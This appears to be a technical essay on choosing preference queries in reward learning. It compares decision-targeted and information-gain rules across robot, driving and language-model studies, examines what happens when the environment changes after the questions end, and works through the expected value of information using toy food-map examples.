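By far the largest gains came from two corridor tasks, in which a simulated robot has to move forward and stop at a goal. One robot swims and the other, called Ant, walks on four legs. The corridor has 13 cells, and the reward is linear in 39 features that describe the robot's position and velocity in each cell. The simulated expert gave short clips of movement numerical ratings instead of comparing them. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings. Expected improvement is a rule that selects clips likely to be rated higher than any so far.

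| Rule | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information Directed, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information Directed, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| Information Directed, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

With frequent updates, the decision-targeted rule led to about 80% less regret than random choice on the first task and 85% less on the second. Information gain led to more regret than random choice on both. The other rules spread their questions over the whole corridor, while Information Directed Reward Learning began with clips near the start and moved to clips farther along as the learned policy began to move down it.

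Updating the candidate policies matters because the first ones reflect beliefs formed before any answers. As answers come in, some of these policies become implausible, and questions that distinguish between them stop being useful. When the candidates were updated only once, at the start, most of the advantage on Ant-Corridor disappeared.

The updates are slow because each one requires the learner to plan new policies. On the corridor tasks, the full method ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three hours for the simpler rules. With a single update, it took about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for Ant.

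Lindner and colleagues also built a neural-network version and tested it on eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using 1,400 comparisons per task. On average it learned good policies faster than information gain or random choice. It clearly did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about the same on Walker2d, a two-legged one. It did worse than random choice on HalfCheetah and a few others, even though HalfCheetah was the only task on which they had tuned the method's settings. With only five runs per task, some of these differences may be due to chance. The neural-network version took about 80 hours on a graphics processor, four times as long as the alternatives.

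### Questions about what the current policy does

A more query-efficient approach is to ask only about behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce. It suits systems that train a policy and a reward model together. The robot acts, the person compares short clips of its behaviour, and the robot uses the updated reward model to improve its policy before the next round.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues, who presented the *DUO* method in 2025, justify this focus by how policies improve. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy using the estimated rewards of the states and actions it visits, so a better estimate for a part of the environment the policy never visits does not help with the next adjustment. The argument fits their system less well, because its training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also learns from stored experience of earlier policies.

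Hu and colleagues had already acted on the same concern in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). As Feng and colleagues describe it, their method, QPA, draws questions only from the robot's most recent experience. Recency is a rough guide, though, since the current policy might still repeat something that the robot did long ago. DUO instead calculates how probable the actions in each stored trajectory are under the current policy:

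O(A) = Σ log π(a|s), summed over the steps of trajectory A.

The method then subtracts the average score of all stored trajectories from each trajectory's score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. It gives trajectories below the average a probability of zero and draws the others in proportion to the result. For example, three trajectories with scores of −10, −12 and −20 have an average of −14. Their scores are 4 above, 2 above and 6 below the average, so the method draws them with probabilities of two thirds, one third and zero.

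DUO cuts random clips from the trajectories it has drawn and pairs them up. Three neural networks, all trained on the same answers, predict which clip in each pair the person will prefer. DUO drops pairs on which all three agree and prioritizes those with the widest range of predictions. It then groups pairs with similar predicted differences in reward and asks about one pair from each group, so that a batch does not contain several versions of the same question.

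With simulated answers, DUO did better than PEBBLE, the method it builds on, and four other recent methods on most of seven robot tasks. On Cheetah run, it finished slightly behind QPA. On Door open, all the methods reached a similar success rate, but DUO needed about 2,760 questions while the others used almost their whole budget. That budget is 5,000 in the paper's text but 4,000 in its figure, so DUO used roughly 30% to 45% fewer questions.

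Feng and colleagues also tested DUO with each part removed in turn and found that the focus on current behaviour, the measure of uncertainty and the grouping all helped. On the hardest walking task, part of DUO's lead came from spreading its questions over a longer stretch of training. The other methods improved with a similar schedule, but DUO stayed ahead.

In a small test, DUO used 150 answers from one real user, who already knew the task, to train a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot then succeeded in all ten trials. With PEBBLE, it could hardly stand up.

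### When the current policy is too narrow a guide

The best policy found so far may not be the best one possible. Suppose the car currently takes the park route every time. Any two complete drives it could show the passenger would both pass the park and cross the bridge, so comparing them reveals nothing about the value of the park, the bridge or the market. The car might learn whether the passenger prefers a faster or slower drive through the park, but not whether to go through the park at all.

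Information Directed Reward Learning avoids this if its candidates include both routes, because the park and the market then have nonzero entries in d. It targets the current decision, which may involve behaviour the robot has not yet tried. A rule based on the current policy is narrower, since it covers only the alternatives that this policy sometimes produces. Random variation during training usually produces some alternatives, but it may not produce an entirely different route.

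Lindner and colleagues also tested a version of their method on the MuJoCo tasks that drew clips only from the current best policy, not from the other candidates. Performance usually got worse, although it improved on the Swimmer task. The other candidates seem useful for supplying questions as well as scoring them, but not on every task.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tests the same issue more broadly. The learner has a fixed set of recorded behaviour without rewards, and can obtain the rewards of only a limited number of states. It treats the missing rewards as zero and trains a policy on the result. Although the feedback consists of rewards rather than comparisons, the question of which states to ask about is much the same.

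Chaudhari and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the states. Uniform choice gives every state the same chance. Visitation favours states that appear often in the recorded data, and its on-policy version favours those the current policy would visit. A guided rule starts like visitation and gradually shifts towards states that lead to the most valuable state found so far. The table gives the average return when the learner obtained rewards for 30% of the states. Higher is better, but returns are comparable only within a row.

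| Task | Uniform | Visitation | On-policy visitation | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Tree | 10.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| CliffWalk | −1,274.6 | −462.5 | −93.0 | −370.0 |
| TwoRooms | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No rule was best on all the tasks. Focusing on the current policy made a large difference on CliffWalk, where a misstep near a cliff is heavily penalized, but uniform choice did best on TwoRooms. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the TwoRooms result to bottlenecks, such as the passage between the two rooms, which matter a great deal but seldom appear in the recorded data. A learner that has not yet found its way through the passage will rarely visit the other room. If it asks only about the states it visits, it may take a long time to discover that the other room is worth reaching.

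They also searched for the best possible sets of states to label. These sets included states along good routes and, in tasks with random outcomes, nearby states from which the system could recover after a mistake. The sets also included traps and other states with penalties, even when the learner could label only a few states. A learner that already has a good policy would have no reason to ask about a trap, because that policy never enters it. Until the learner has such a policy, it may need to know the trap's reward to tell a good route from a bad one.

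Missing a state may do more harm in this study than in preference learning. The learner assigns an unlabelled trap a value of zero, so it has no reason to avoid the trap. A reward model that generalizes from similar states could flag the trap as possibly bad before any query about it.

### How large the savings are, and how reliable

The largest gains appear in tasks with many unknown rewards, only a few of which affect the choice of policy. The server task had 900 unknown values and needed questions about only 12% of them. Mobile had 19 weights but at most 32 sampled paths, and the corridor tasks had 39 features spread over cells that the robot might never need to cross. The standard Driver task showed little or no gain because it has just four features, so most questions about the reward also help decide how to drive. Maximum regret and information gain finished with equal results on that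 task, and Information Directed Reward Learning was only slightly ahead.

The size of the saving depends on the measure. The 80% and 85% reductions in regret on the corridor tasks were measured after 20 ratings, and they don't show how many ratings the other rules would have needed to reach the same regret. The figure for DUO on Door open counts questions, but it comes from one task and a method with several other improvements.

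The gains are also inconsistent. Random choice beat Information Directed Reward Learning on some MuJoCo tasks and beat the on-policy rules on TwoRooms. Every answer in these five studies was simulated, except those from the one person who trained the robot with DUO, whereas the studies of information gain described earlier included real people. It is therefore reasonable to expect a decision-targeted rule to save questions in a fixed environment with many irrelevant rewards, but a designer should still compare it with random choice on the task at hand.

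Asking fewer questions also leaves the reward estimate less accurate in the rest of the environment. In Lindner and colleagues' small test environments, their rule found better policies than the alternatives, but its average error in predicting reward across all states was usually higher. They caution that it might not be the best choice for learning a reward that has to work in other environments.

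## What happens when the environment changes after the questions end

In the earlier route example, the car could drive through the park or past the market, and it crossed the same bridge either way. Under a decision-targeted rule, the car would therefore not ask about the bridge. Suppose the questions end after the passenger has rated the park four times. The car estimates the park at 6, the market at 4.5 and the bridge at 5, and takes the park route every day. Then a tunnel opens beside the bridge. The car has learned from trips elsewhere that the passenger values tunnels at 4, so it keeps using the bridge. But this passenger is afraid of heights and values the bridge at only 1, so every trip is now worth 3 less than it would be through the tunnel.

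### How a skipped question turns into a mistake

Four ratings reduce the standard deviation of the car's belief about the park from 2 to about 0.5. None of the answers is about the bridge, and the car treats the places as independent, so its belief about the bridge keeps a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.

The car then has to turn its beliefs into a plan. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm finishes by planning for the mean of the learned reward, and Wilde and colleagues' algorithm similarly plans for the average weights. Both are point estimates, which keep one value for each reward or weight and drop the uncertainty around it. The car's planner receives a 6 for the park, based on four answers, and a 5 for the bridge, based on none, and treats both numbers as equally certain.

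This does no harm until the tunnel opens. With the places ordered (park, market, bridge, tunnel), the old choice depended on the occupancy difference d = (1, −1, 0, 0), and the new one depends on d = (0, 0, 1, −1). The variance of the difference in return, dᵀΣd, is about 0.5 for the old choice and 16 for the new one.

Planning for the mean reward maximizes expected return over the whole distribution, because return is linear in the rewards. A car that stored its uncertainty about the rewards but maximized only expected return would still cross the bridge, but it could also calculate that the tunnel has a 40% chance of being better and that its own expected regret is about 1.15 per trip. One rating of the bridge would cut that regret to about 0.05. If the passenger is there to answer, skipping the question earlier only delays it. The serious losses occur when nobody is available to answer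 or when the car fails to detect that it should ask.

A neural-network reward model may not even stay near a sensible starting belief in states that its training did not cover. *GIFT* (2026), a method for adapting robots to new situations, is motivated by the problem that a learned reward can give such states arbitrary or misleading values. The error then depends on how the network extrapolates.

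### Four kinds of change

The tunnel changes the available options. New objects and new layouts do too, because they let the system trade away something that it previously always had or never had.

A change in dynamics can make a distinction matter even when the options look the same as before. Suppose the faster of two drives scores 0.5 higher on speed, which is worth 0.3 to a passenger with a weight of 0.6 on speed. On a dry road neither drive skids, so the car has no need to ask how bad a skid would be. On ice, the faster drive skids on one trip in ten and the slower one never does. The slower drive is then better for any such passenger who considers a skid worse than a loss of 3, since 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

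Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much error can remain when a reward is learned under a single set of dynamics. They used demonstrations instead of comparisons, in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they planned with the learned reward in 1,000 environments with new dynamics and recorded the worst regret. It was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment and 0.03 when they came in turn from ten environments that differed from each other to a similar degree. In a second set, where some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the figures were 0.24 and 0.20, so using several environments helped much less. Part of the error comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, and more demonstrations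 in the same environments cannot remove it.

Changed starting states can have the same effect. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from one track to another. One reward function minimizes the number of people harmed, and another forbids diverting the train towards anyone. If one track is always empty, or the current track always has fewer people on it, both rewards lead to the same action every time. They lead to different actions only when the current track has more people on it and the other track is not empty. A learner that never starts in such a situation has no reason to find out which reward is right.

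Finally, a feature may take values outside the range that the learner has seen. If two candidate drives on a city street differ in speed by 0.1, an error of 0.5 in the weight on speed shifts the gap in their estimated rewards by 0.05. On a motorway, where speeds differ by 1, the same error shifts the gap by 0.5. The assumption that reward is linear can also fail. A passenger may not care whether the car stays 5 or 10 metres from other vehicles but may care a great deal if it comes within 1 metre. A learner that asked only about a quiet road would give clearance a weight near zero, and more such questions would only make it more confident in that weight.

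### When success in one scene predicts success in another

Not every change to the environment does damage. Wilde and colleagues tested how well the errors in one driving scene predict the errors in others. They drew 40 random sets of weights to represent users and generated 200 estimates of each set. For every estimate, they calculated the weight error and the path error in the original Driver scene, then the path error in five new scenes where the other vehicle started in a new position.

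The table gives the correlation between each error in the original scene and the path error in the new ones.

| Task | What changed | Path error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Starting position of the other vehicle | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended Driver | Starting position of the other vehicle | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile | Start and goal of the robot | None | None |

On Driver, path error in the original scene accounts for about 85% of the variation in later path error (0.92 squared), while weight error accounts for about 8%. But when weight error was below 0.01 (an alignment of at least 0.98), the path was optimal in every scene. With larger weight errors, the same error could go with good or bad driving.

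The test compares two ways of measuring error, not query rules, so its results do not show that decision-targeted rules are better, even though these rules aim at low path error. Wilde and colleagues generated the estimates separately from the questioning, so the correlations describe estimates in general. Questions chosen for one scene could produce a different pattern, with low path error in that scene but some weights left almost at their starting values. The changes to the scenes were also mild, since only the other vehicle's starting position varied and no scene had ice or a much faster road.

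Mobile differs from the driving scenes because 18 of its 19 weights each describe one area of the floor, and a robot with a new start and goal may cross different areas. The learner cannot infer from the user's dislike of one corner how the user feels about the opposite corner. In driving, speed and distance to other vehicles matter in every scene, so what the learner finds out in one scene applies in the next.

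A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose the learner's beliefs about the rewards are normally distributed and it has learned the difference in return for the old choice exactly. The variance that remains in the difference for the new choice is

remaining variance = (1 − ρ²) × starting variance,

where ρ is the correlation between the two differences under the learner's initial beliefs. The table applies the formula to earlier examples, with independent and equally uncertain weights on speed and clearance.

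| Old choice | New choice | ρ | Variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, difference (0.5, −0.7) | Similar traffic, difference (0.4, −0.8) | 0.99 | 2% |
| Empty road, difference (0.5, 0) | Traffic, difference (0.5, −0.7) | 0.58 | 66% |
| Park or market | Bridge or tunnel | 0 | 100% |

Moving the other vehicle in the Driver scene probably resembles the first row, and changing the start and goal on Mobile resembles the last.

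Mobile is also the task where the maximum regret rule had its clearest advantage, probably because most of its features are local. When a single task involves only a few of the features, a decision-targeted rule can skip most questions, but the answers it collects are of little use in the next task. The corridor tasks of Lindner and colleagues have the same structure. Designers should therefore be most careful about reusing a learned reward where the rule saved the most questions.

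### A trap that the training environment hides

Reddy and colleagues tested an agent on a danger it rarely encounters during training. The agent moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner in training and in the upper right corner in testing, where it has to get around the trap to reach the goal. The dynamics and the true reward stay the same. A simulated user labels individual moves as good, unsafe or neutral, with rewards of 1, −10 and 0.

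Two baseline methods used questions only about moves the agent made in the training environment. In one, the agent followed the policy that looked best under the current reward model, much like the rules based on current behaviour in the previous section. In the other, it moved at random. In both, the agent started far from the trap and rarely came near it. The resulting reward models identified no unsafe states. In testing, the agent never completed the task and ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

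The remedy that Reddy and colleagues propose, called ReQueST, asks about hypothetical behaviour. It first learns a model of which situations and movements are realistic, then searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is how probable the trajectory is under that model, λ sets how much realism counts, and J(τ) scores how useful the question would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. They give high scores to trajectories whose reward is uncertain, whose predicted reward is high, whose predicted reward is low, and that are unlike anything the user has labelled so far. On the navigation task λ was zero, so a question could show a jump to any point on the map, including the trap.

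With these questions, the reward model classified all the unsafe states correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. The questions also corrected a false extrapolation. ReQueST starts from a few demonstrations, which showed neutral states near the starting corner and good ones a little farther up and to the right, so the early reward model predicted that states even farther in that direction would be better still. ReQueST asked about the upper right corner, the user labelled it neutral, and the prediction changed before the agent acted on it.

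The experiment is better evidence about the question set than about the query rule. Random movement does not target any decision, yet it failed as badly as following the current policy. The trap is like the pear on the food map, so a parameter-targeted rule limited to moves near the starting corner would probably have missed it too. When Reddy and colleagues let a random rule ask about points anywhere on the map, ReQueST's only remaining advantage on this task was that it needed fewer questions.

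Reddy and colleagues set up the task as a sanity check in which unrestricted questions should succeed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary changes in the environment. The results also come from three runs with a simulated user. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later report in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that the method works in complex 3D environments with feedback entirely from real people.

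Hypothetical questions are less useful when the environment doesn't change. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse, because some of its questions were about situations that never arose there. ReQueST also needs a model that can generate the situations that matter later. In a second test, the system had to recognize handwritten digits from 0 to 4 when the training environment contained only 5 to 9. ReQueST's questions could include the missing digits because its image model had been trained on all ten.

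### A comparison that still seems to be missing

The obvious experiment would run a decision-targeted rule and a parameter-targeted rule on the same pool of questions in one environment, stop both after the same number of answers, and compare their regret in a changed environment. No published study appears to have done this. Wilde and colleagues came close. Their paper includes both kinds of rule and five altered driving scenes, but it does not report how the weights learned by each rule performed in those scenes.

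Lindner and colleagues base their caution about other environments on the design of their rule rather than on a transfer experiment. They suggest that a future version could aim at good policies over a distribution of environments. They learn a reward function instead of a policy partly because policies tend to generalize poorly between environments. But if the questions stop as soon as the learner has identified the best policy, the reward function may contain little more information than that policy, and much of the expected advantage in transfer would disappear.

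*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) tests learned rewards in separate environments. Its method draws possible weights from the current belief, plans the best behaviour for each, and asks the person to compare the results in newly designed scenes. It performed better than earlier methods in the test environments. But the method changes both how the learner forms its questions and where it asks them, so the result cannot show how much each change contributed. Ellis and colleagues' transfer experiments use a learner that accounts for the deployment environment while it is still asking questions.

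The case against decision-targeted rules after the environment changes therefore rests mainly on mathematical analysis of which rewards the answers can distinguish, supported by experiments on related problems. The analysis shows that a loss is possible, but not how often real changes of environment cause one.

### Preference data for language models

Developers also use comparisons to train language models, usually by asking which of two responses to a prompt is better. In this setting, a changed environment could be a new kind of prompt, such as programming tasks when the comparisons covered everyday conversation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test ways of choosing the comparisons, but none of those discussed here chooses them in one domain and tests the result in another that was deliberately left out.

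*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the comparison of query rules. For each prompt, 30 language models supply responses, a selection rule picks two, and a large language model judges which is better. Two of the rules come from methods for finding the best response with little regret, which makes them similar to decision-targeted rules. A third picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain, regardless of response quality, so it is closer to a parameter-targeted rule. Two new rules, which pick pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, did better than all three. Their datasets matched or beat those built with fixed selection methods while using as little as one sixth of the data.

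Melikidze and colleagues tested the trained models on mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions, among other things. These benchmarks cover more than a single environment, but they do not isolate a domain that the questions left out. The rules also select pairs of responses to a given prompt, not the subjects that the prompts cover, so a rule can pick excellent pairs about cooking and still leave the model with no preference data about medicine.

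*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model from comparisons without a separate reward model. They selected the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in quality. Models trained this way won about as many comparisons as models trained on randomly selected pairs, although each round took about 20 times as long.

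Oh and colleagues also ran seven standard benchmarks to check whether the models kept their general abilities. With a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons against their starting versions but lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy. A model can therefore score well on the kind of question used in training while getting worse at other tasks, much as zero regret on the empty road did not reveal the wrong weight on clearance. Active selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained to be harmless. Random selection lowered its accuracy by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, while active selection left it almost unchanged. However, the random results varied widely between runs, and the two selection methods differed much less for the two stronger models in the same test. Oh and colleagues leave other domains, such as programming and long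 reasoning, to future work.

Other tests stay closer to the training data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has reward models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, but the prompts come from the same dataset as the questions. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trains reward models on a selected 10% of existing datasets and reports separate scores for chat, safety and reasoning. These scores can show uneven performance, but none of these areas was excluded from the data in advance.

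*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) argues that fixed test sets often fail to measure how reward models handle unfamiliar prompts. It instead looks for the responses on which two reward models disagree most and has a judge decide which model is right. Researchers could make the missing comparison the same way, by training one reward model with each kind of query rule, finding the prompts from a new domain on which the two models disagree most, and asking people which one is right.

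### A small budget limits both kinds of rule

A parameter-targeted rule might not have asked the crucial question either. If the car can ask only a few questions, the rule may select ones about the viewpoint, the market and the colour of the seats, leaving the car with no information about the bridge when the tunnel opens. The results on Mobile support this argument. Both rules estimated the weights equally badly there, so information gain provided no extra knowledge to use with a new start and goal.

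A variation on the food map shows when the reply works. Suppose each map offers a choice between two foods, and the map after the shift has two foods that were not on the first. The learner's beliefs about the foods are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation, and the person's ratings are exact. The decision-targeted rule selects the two foods on the first map for the person to rate, then stops. The parameter-targeted rule selects unrated foods at random, since they are all equally informative. The table gives the expected regret in standard deviations of a food's value.

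| Unknown foods | Ratings allowed | Decision-targeted, first map | Decision-targeted, after shift | Parameter-targeted, either map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

With 20 foods and two ratings, the parameter-targeted rule loses 0.49 on the first map and gains only about 0.08 after the shift. The reply is convincing here, because a few questions spread over many unknowns give little protection. With four foods and two ratings, the rule loses 0.20 on the first map and gains 0.36 after the shift. Spreading the ratings works surprisingly well because rating just one of the two foods in a choice removes about 70% of the expected regret.

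The reply becomes weaker as the budget grows. If the person is willing to give ten ratings, the decision-targeted rule uses only two. The learner could settle the first choice with those two and still ask about eight of the other 18 foods. Which eight it should ask about depends on which foods later maps are likely to offer.

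## What a question is worth when several decisions may follow

To choose well among the remaining foods, the learner has to account for later maps when valuing each question. The standard measure is the expected value of information, which is how much the learner expects the answer to improve its return. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) credits Howard with the foundational work on this measure in decision theory, and Raiffa and Schlaifer with defining it for picking the best of several options.

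### The value of an answer for one decision

If the learner asks nothing, it follows the policy with the highest expected return under its current beliefs. If it asks question Q and hears answer q, it updates its beliefs and follows whichever policy is then best. The expected value of information is the difference,

EVOI(Q) = Σ P(q | Q) · max E[V(π) | Q, q] − max E[V(π)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and each maximum over the policies. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses this quantity to choose preference questions, and suggests it as a guide to when to stop asking.

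The return of the truly best policy doesn't depend on what the learner asks, so the value of a question is also the expected drop in regret. This value is never negative, because the learner can always keep its old policy, and it is zero if the old policy would still be best after every possible answer.

For the food map, suppose that each food is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the person, independently of the others, and that a rating reveals the exact value. The figures below are a made-up illustration based on these assumptions.

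On the first map, only the apple and the corn affect the choice. With no ratings, the robot expects 0.5 from either. If it knows the apple's value, it takes the apple when that value is above 0.5 and the corn otherwise, and expects 0.625. If it knows both values, it expects 2/3, the average of the larger of the two. The expected regret is 1/6 with no rating, 1/24 with one and 0 with two. Rating the apple first is worth 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8, while rating the cherry is worth nothing.

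### Adding up the value over environments

When the robot may face several environments, each gets a weight w, equal to its probability times its stakes. The total value of a question is

Σ w(e) · EVOI(Q in environment e), summed over the environments e.

If the new map has a 10% chance of appearing but would stay in use five times as long as the first, its weight is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first. The values can be added because the robot knows which map it is on and can choose a separate policy for each. If it had to use one policy for all maps, it would need the policy that is best on average, and the formula would no longer hold.

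A decision-targeted rule gives all the weight to the current environment. Information gain, the parameter-targeted rule, also serves one particular decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) explains that choosing experiments by a measure of uncertainty implicitly assumes some later decision. For information gain, the decision is to report a probability distribution over the unknowns, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. This fits Lindley's purpose in proposing the measure in 1956, which was to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach decisions. A robot that has to collect food faces a different task, so information gain is no more neutral between maps than any other choice of weights.

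### When one question is better for every decision

The learner would not need weights if one question were better than another for every possible decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this happens. In his terms, an experiment is any procedure whose result depends on an unknown state of the world. Here the question is the experiment and the person's reward function is the state.

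Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when someone who has the first experiment's result could simulate the second's by adding noise, without knowing the state.

One direction is easy, because a learner that can imitate the second experiment can copy any strategy based on it and so do at least as well. The other direction is harder, and in 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for problems with two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

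A careful rating of the apple is more informative than the same rating with random error added. Rating both the apple and the corn is more informative than comparing them, because the robot can work out the comparison from the ratings. In many other pairs, neither question is more informative than the other. By the theorem, the first question is then better for some decision and the second is better for another.

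Suppose a third map offers a choice between the apple and a biscuit, which the robot already knows is worth 0.5. The table gives the value of each of three requests the robot could make to the person, assuming comparisons are as reliable as ratings.

| Request | Value for apple or corn | Value for apple or biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the apple with the corn | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Rate the apple | 0.125 | 0.125 |
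| Rate both the apple and the corn | 0.167 | 0.125 |

The comparison settles the first choice but gives little information about how good the apple is. The apple's expected value rises only to 2/3 if it wins and falls to 1/3 if it loses. Rating the apple is less useful for the first choice but more useful for the second.

The theorem guarantees a reversal for some decision, but the robot may never face that decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes several attempts to rank more pairs of experiments by restricting the kinds of decision considered. A weighted list of maps is the most extreme such restriction. It gives every question a single value, so any two can be ranked, but the quality of the ranking depends on the quality of the list.

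Blackwell's test is still useful for ruling out questions. Blackwell also proved that if one experiment can imitate another, it can still do so when each is combined with the same independent experiment. So if one question can imitate another that takes the same effort, a learner can discard the second without first deciding what else to ask or which maps matter. This requires the person's errors on different questions to be independent.

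### Why the system has to reconsider its policy

More information can lower a system's expected return unless the system chooses its best policy again after each answer. Suppose the robot expects 0.6 from the pear and 0.5 from the cherry, but is programmed to always choose a rated food over an unrated one. Before any ratings, it takes the pear. If someone rates the cherry, it takes the cherry whatever the rating, and its expected return falls to 0.5.

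Iqbal and Rainforth prove that harm of this kind is possible under many fixed rules for turning data into actions. They also simulate a case in which one party collects data and another acts on them. A manufacturer inspects up to 30 batches from a lot of goods, and a more sceptical consumer then decides whether to accept the lot. One inspection policy targeted only the manufacturer's decision and stopped before the fifteenth inspection on 73% of the lots. The consumer accepted fewer than 1% of them, and the average loss was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for random inspection. A policy trained to account for the consumer's rule reduced the loss to 0.27.

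The manufacturer and the consumer faced the same decision about the same goods, but stopping early was costly because the consumer started from different beliefs and required more evidence. A designer who passes a learned reward to someone else's planning software should therefore check how that software treats uncertain rewards before deciding to stop asking questions.

### What two ratings should buy

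On the second food map, the robot chooses between the cherry and the pear. Let the first map have weight 1 and the second have weight p. If the robot must choose two ratings in advance, the expected regret is as follows.

| Foods to rate | Regret on first map | Weighted regret on new map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and corn | 0 | p/6 | p/6 |
| One food from each map's choice | 1/24 | p/24 | (1 + p)/24 |
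| Two of the four at random | 1/18 | p/18 | (1 + p)/18 |

Four foods make six possible pairs. One pair covers the first map's choice, one covers the new map's choice, and the other four contain one food from each, which gives the average of 1/18 in the last row.

Splitting the ratings is better than using both on the first map when p is above 1/3, because (1 + p)/24 is then less than p/6. Even random choice is better than using both on the first map once p exceeds 1/2. Splitting can be better even when the new map is less important than the current one, because the first rating in each choice removes three quarters of the expected regret and the second removes only the remaining quarter.

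The exact threshold depends on the learner's beliefs. If the values follow a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, splitting is worthwhile when p is above about 0.41.

A larger simulation by Iqbal and Rainforth also favours splitting. An experimenter had 24 noisy measurements to spread over 16 candidates, such as possible drugs. Two decision makers with different rules would each pick from a subset of the candidates. Planning the measurements for both decision makers gave a lower average loss than planning them for one alone, even the one that made the better single target. The advantage was largest when the two subsets had few candidates in common. The two food maps are a similar case, since they share none of the foods that decide the choice.

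Where the choices do overlap, a question may help with a later map without being less useful for the current decision. If the new map offered the apple or the pear, a first rating of the apple would be worth (1 + p)/8, and a first rating of the corn only 1/8. The two ratings are equally good for the current decision, so any positive p is a reason to start with the apple.

Such near-ties may be common. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) found that a much wider range of experiments is nearly optimal for making a good decision than information gain would suggest. Their problems included locating a source and managing an epidemic, but not learning preferences. If the same is true of preference questions, a learner will often have several good questions for the current task and can pick one that also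 helps with later tasks.

### Letting the first answer guide the second question

The robot can do better by waiting for the first answer before it chooses the second question. Suppose the person rates the apple at 0.9. The corn then has a one in ten chance of being better, and when it is better, the average difference is 0.05, so asking for its rating is worth 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A first rating for the new map is worth p/8, which is more than 0.005 when p exceeds 0.04.

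If the person instead rates the apple at 0.5, rating the corn is worth 0.125, as much as rating the apple was. The robot should then stay with the first map unless p is above 1. The value of further questions about the current decision therefore falls on average, but it stays high when an answer leaves the options close in value.

Since the apple's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the robot should ask its second question on the new map with probability √p, for p up to 1. That is 20% of the time when p is 0.04 and 58% when p is 1/3. At p = 1/3, this rule gives a total expected regret of about 0.040, compared with 0.056 for either asking both questions on the first map or committing in advance to one on each.

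The robot may also be able to ask for more ratings after it has settled the first choice. Suppose each rating takes up some of the person's time, worth 0.01 in the same units as the value of the food. The first rating for the new map is worth p/8, so the robot should ask for it when p exceeds 0.08. The second is worth p/24 on average, so the threshold is 0.24. Again, the robot can wait for the first answer before deciding whether to ask for the second rating. If the person rates the cherry at 0.5, the second rating is worth asking for when p exceeds 0.08, but if the rating is 0.9, p must exceed 2.

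### Questions that are valuable only together

Like the standard query rules, all these choices are based only on the value of the next question. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that this can miss two questions that are valuable together but have no value alone.

Suppose a new route offers the pear and a fig, both with unknown values between 0 and 1, while the familiar route offers food worth 1.6. If the person rates only the pear, the new route has an expected value of at most 1.5 (1 for the pear plus 0.5 for the fig), so the robot will not switch. Rating only the fig cannot change the choice either. If the person rates both, the new route is better 8% of the time, and the two ratings together are worth about 0.011. A one-step rule misses this gain because it gives each rating a value of zero.

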